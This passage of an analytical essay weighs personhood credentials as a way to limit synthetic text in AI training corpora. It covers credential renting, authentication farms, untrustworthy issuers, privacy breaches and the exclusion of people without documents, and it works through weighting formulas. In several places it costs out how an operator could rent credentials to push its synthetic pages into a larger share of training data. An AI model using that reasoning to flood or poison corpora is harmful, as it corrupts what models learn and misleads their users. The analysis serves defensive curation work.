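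The rule would also count the 300 honest authors of AI text as 300 sources, even if they all used the same chatbot and repeated its mistakes. A curator who treated verification as a sign of quality and stopped looking for repeated content could end up with a worse corpus than before.

Another drawback of equal weight is that a botanist who had described 400 plants would count no more than someone who had written one paragraph about a houseplant. A curator could instead use the same square-root weights as for domains, which would give the botanist 20 times the weight of the other writer. But an operator with 9,000 pages and one credential would then count as much as about 95 people with one page each.

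### Renting credentials

The price of a credential is the crucial number in the table. Without any limit on identities, an operator needed 538 pages to supply 35% of the text on a subject with 1,000 human documents. Under the one-person rule, it would also need 538 credentials. If people rented theirs out for $20 each, the credentials would cost $10,760 on top of about $1,210 for the pages, making the attack about ten times as expensive. In the earlier voting example, where winning was worth $10,000 to a publisher, each extra vote would cost $22.25, and the lead that a safe rule must require would fall to about 225 pages, compared with about 690 under a domain cap.

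Nobody knows what the real price would be, but similar markets suggest it could be low. People already solve CAPTCHAs for bots very cheaply, and Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. They expect "authentication farms", in which people verify accounts and hand them over to bots, wherever a service doesn't limit how often someone can use a credential.

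A limit should help with accounts, because people who lend out their only account on a service can't use it themselves. It helps less with publishing, because most people never write anything for the web and could sell an allowance of 20 pages a year without giving up anything they use. If one in 10,000 of World's 18 million verified people sold theirs, an operator could gather 1,800 credentials, enough for 64% of the weight in the example.

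Regular renewal makes stolen credentials less useful, but someone who sells a credential willingly can renew it for the buyer. Suspending people caught selling would be a stronger deterrent if the same credential also gave access to things they need, such as a bank account. However, an honest author suspended by mistake would lose that access too.

### Trust in issuers and privacy

An issuer can create credentials instead of renting them. Adler and colleagues warn that issuers might grant fraudulent credentials for their own purposes or become less trustworthy over time. This is especially dangerous when governments are the issuers, because some of them run propaganda. If a curator accepted credentials from every state, a government could invent 1,000 citizens, as many as there are honest authors in the example.

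Outside audits would make this riskier for the issuer. A curator could also limit the combined weight of each issuer's credentials, though that would treat the real citizens of a dishonest state unfairly. Refusing the issuer's credentials would exclude those citizens entirely. The curator would then be deciding which governments to trust, which is harder to defend than a rule about duplicate text.

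Commercial issuers have their own interests, so Adler and colleagues ask for close attention to issuers' incentives, particularly when a system has a cryptocurrency attached. For example, Torpey reports that some of the first financial firms to sign up for World's Zoom service, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought World's token. This doesn't show that any credential is false.

Privacy is a concern even with an honest issuer, because someone has to look at the documents or the irises. In September 2026 the company IDScan confirmed a breach after 170 million identity documents went on sale (McConvey, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*). Supporters of personhood credentials can reasonably reply that such breaches strengthen their case, because people who proved their identity once, to an issuer that kept as little as possible, would not have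 to send a passport photo to every website that asked. But a dishonest site could still trick people into uploading documents by pretending that their credential needed renewal, and the credential would not stop ordinary browser tracking by websites.

### People who could not or would not sign

According to figures cited by Adler and colleagues, about 850 million people have no official identity document, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees are especially likely to struggle to get identification. A corpus that favoured verified authors would contain mostly other people's accounts of these people's lives. Issuers that rely on fingerprints, irises or personal acquaintance could reach some people without papers, but each would need offices or equipment where those people live.

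Other people have identity documents but also good reasons not to use them. A dissident may doubt that a pseudonym is untraceable, and could be right if the government controls the credential's issuer or the dissident's phone. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to its critics. Adler and colleagues prefer to keep verification optional but recognise that readers may come to dismiss people who don't verify. Giving unverified pages less weight in training would similarly discount these people's writing, though they could remain anonymous.

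Honest authors may also see little reason to get a credential. Bandara and colleagues cite figures from the internet company Cloudflare showing that, by mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler had collected 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back to a website. Few hobby bloggers would apply for a credential for the benefit of a crawler that sends them so few visitors, while an operator who wants to influence models has a strong reason to apply. If only 50 of the 1,000 honest authors signed their pages, an operator with 50 rented credentials would have half the weight among signed pages. Meir and colleagues found the same problem in elections where honest voters abstain and fakes all vote.

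### Text that carries no credential

Almost all existing text lacks a signature linked to a personhood credential, and most of it will never have one. Many of its authors have died, forgotten their old pages or lost access to them. A developer who trained only on signed pages would have to discard nearly all of the web.

Archive dates offer a way round part of the problem, because pages that predate chatbots don't need a signature. In the earlier example, a corpus had 400 human documents from before ChatGPT's release, 600 from after it and 538 recent synthetic ones, for a synthetic share of 35%. Suppose the authors of 60 of the 600 recent human documents had signed them. A curator could give full weight to the old and the signed documents, and one-tenth weight to everything else:

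α = 53.8 / (400 + 60 + 54 + 53.8) = 9.5%

Giving all recent text half weight had lowered the synthetic share only to 28%. Lowering it further in this way would also cut 540 recent human documents, nine in ten, to a tenth of their previous weight. Setting that reduced weight to zero would remove the synthetic text completely but leave only 60 documents about events since 2022.

The operator could respond by renting credentials. If it signed 100 of its 538 pages with 100 different credentials, α would rise from 9.5% to about 22%. The curator would give each of those 100 pages ten times the weight of an unsigned page by an honest author.
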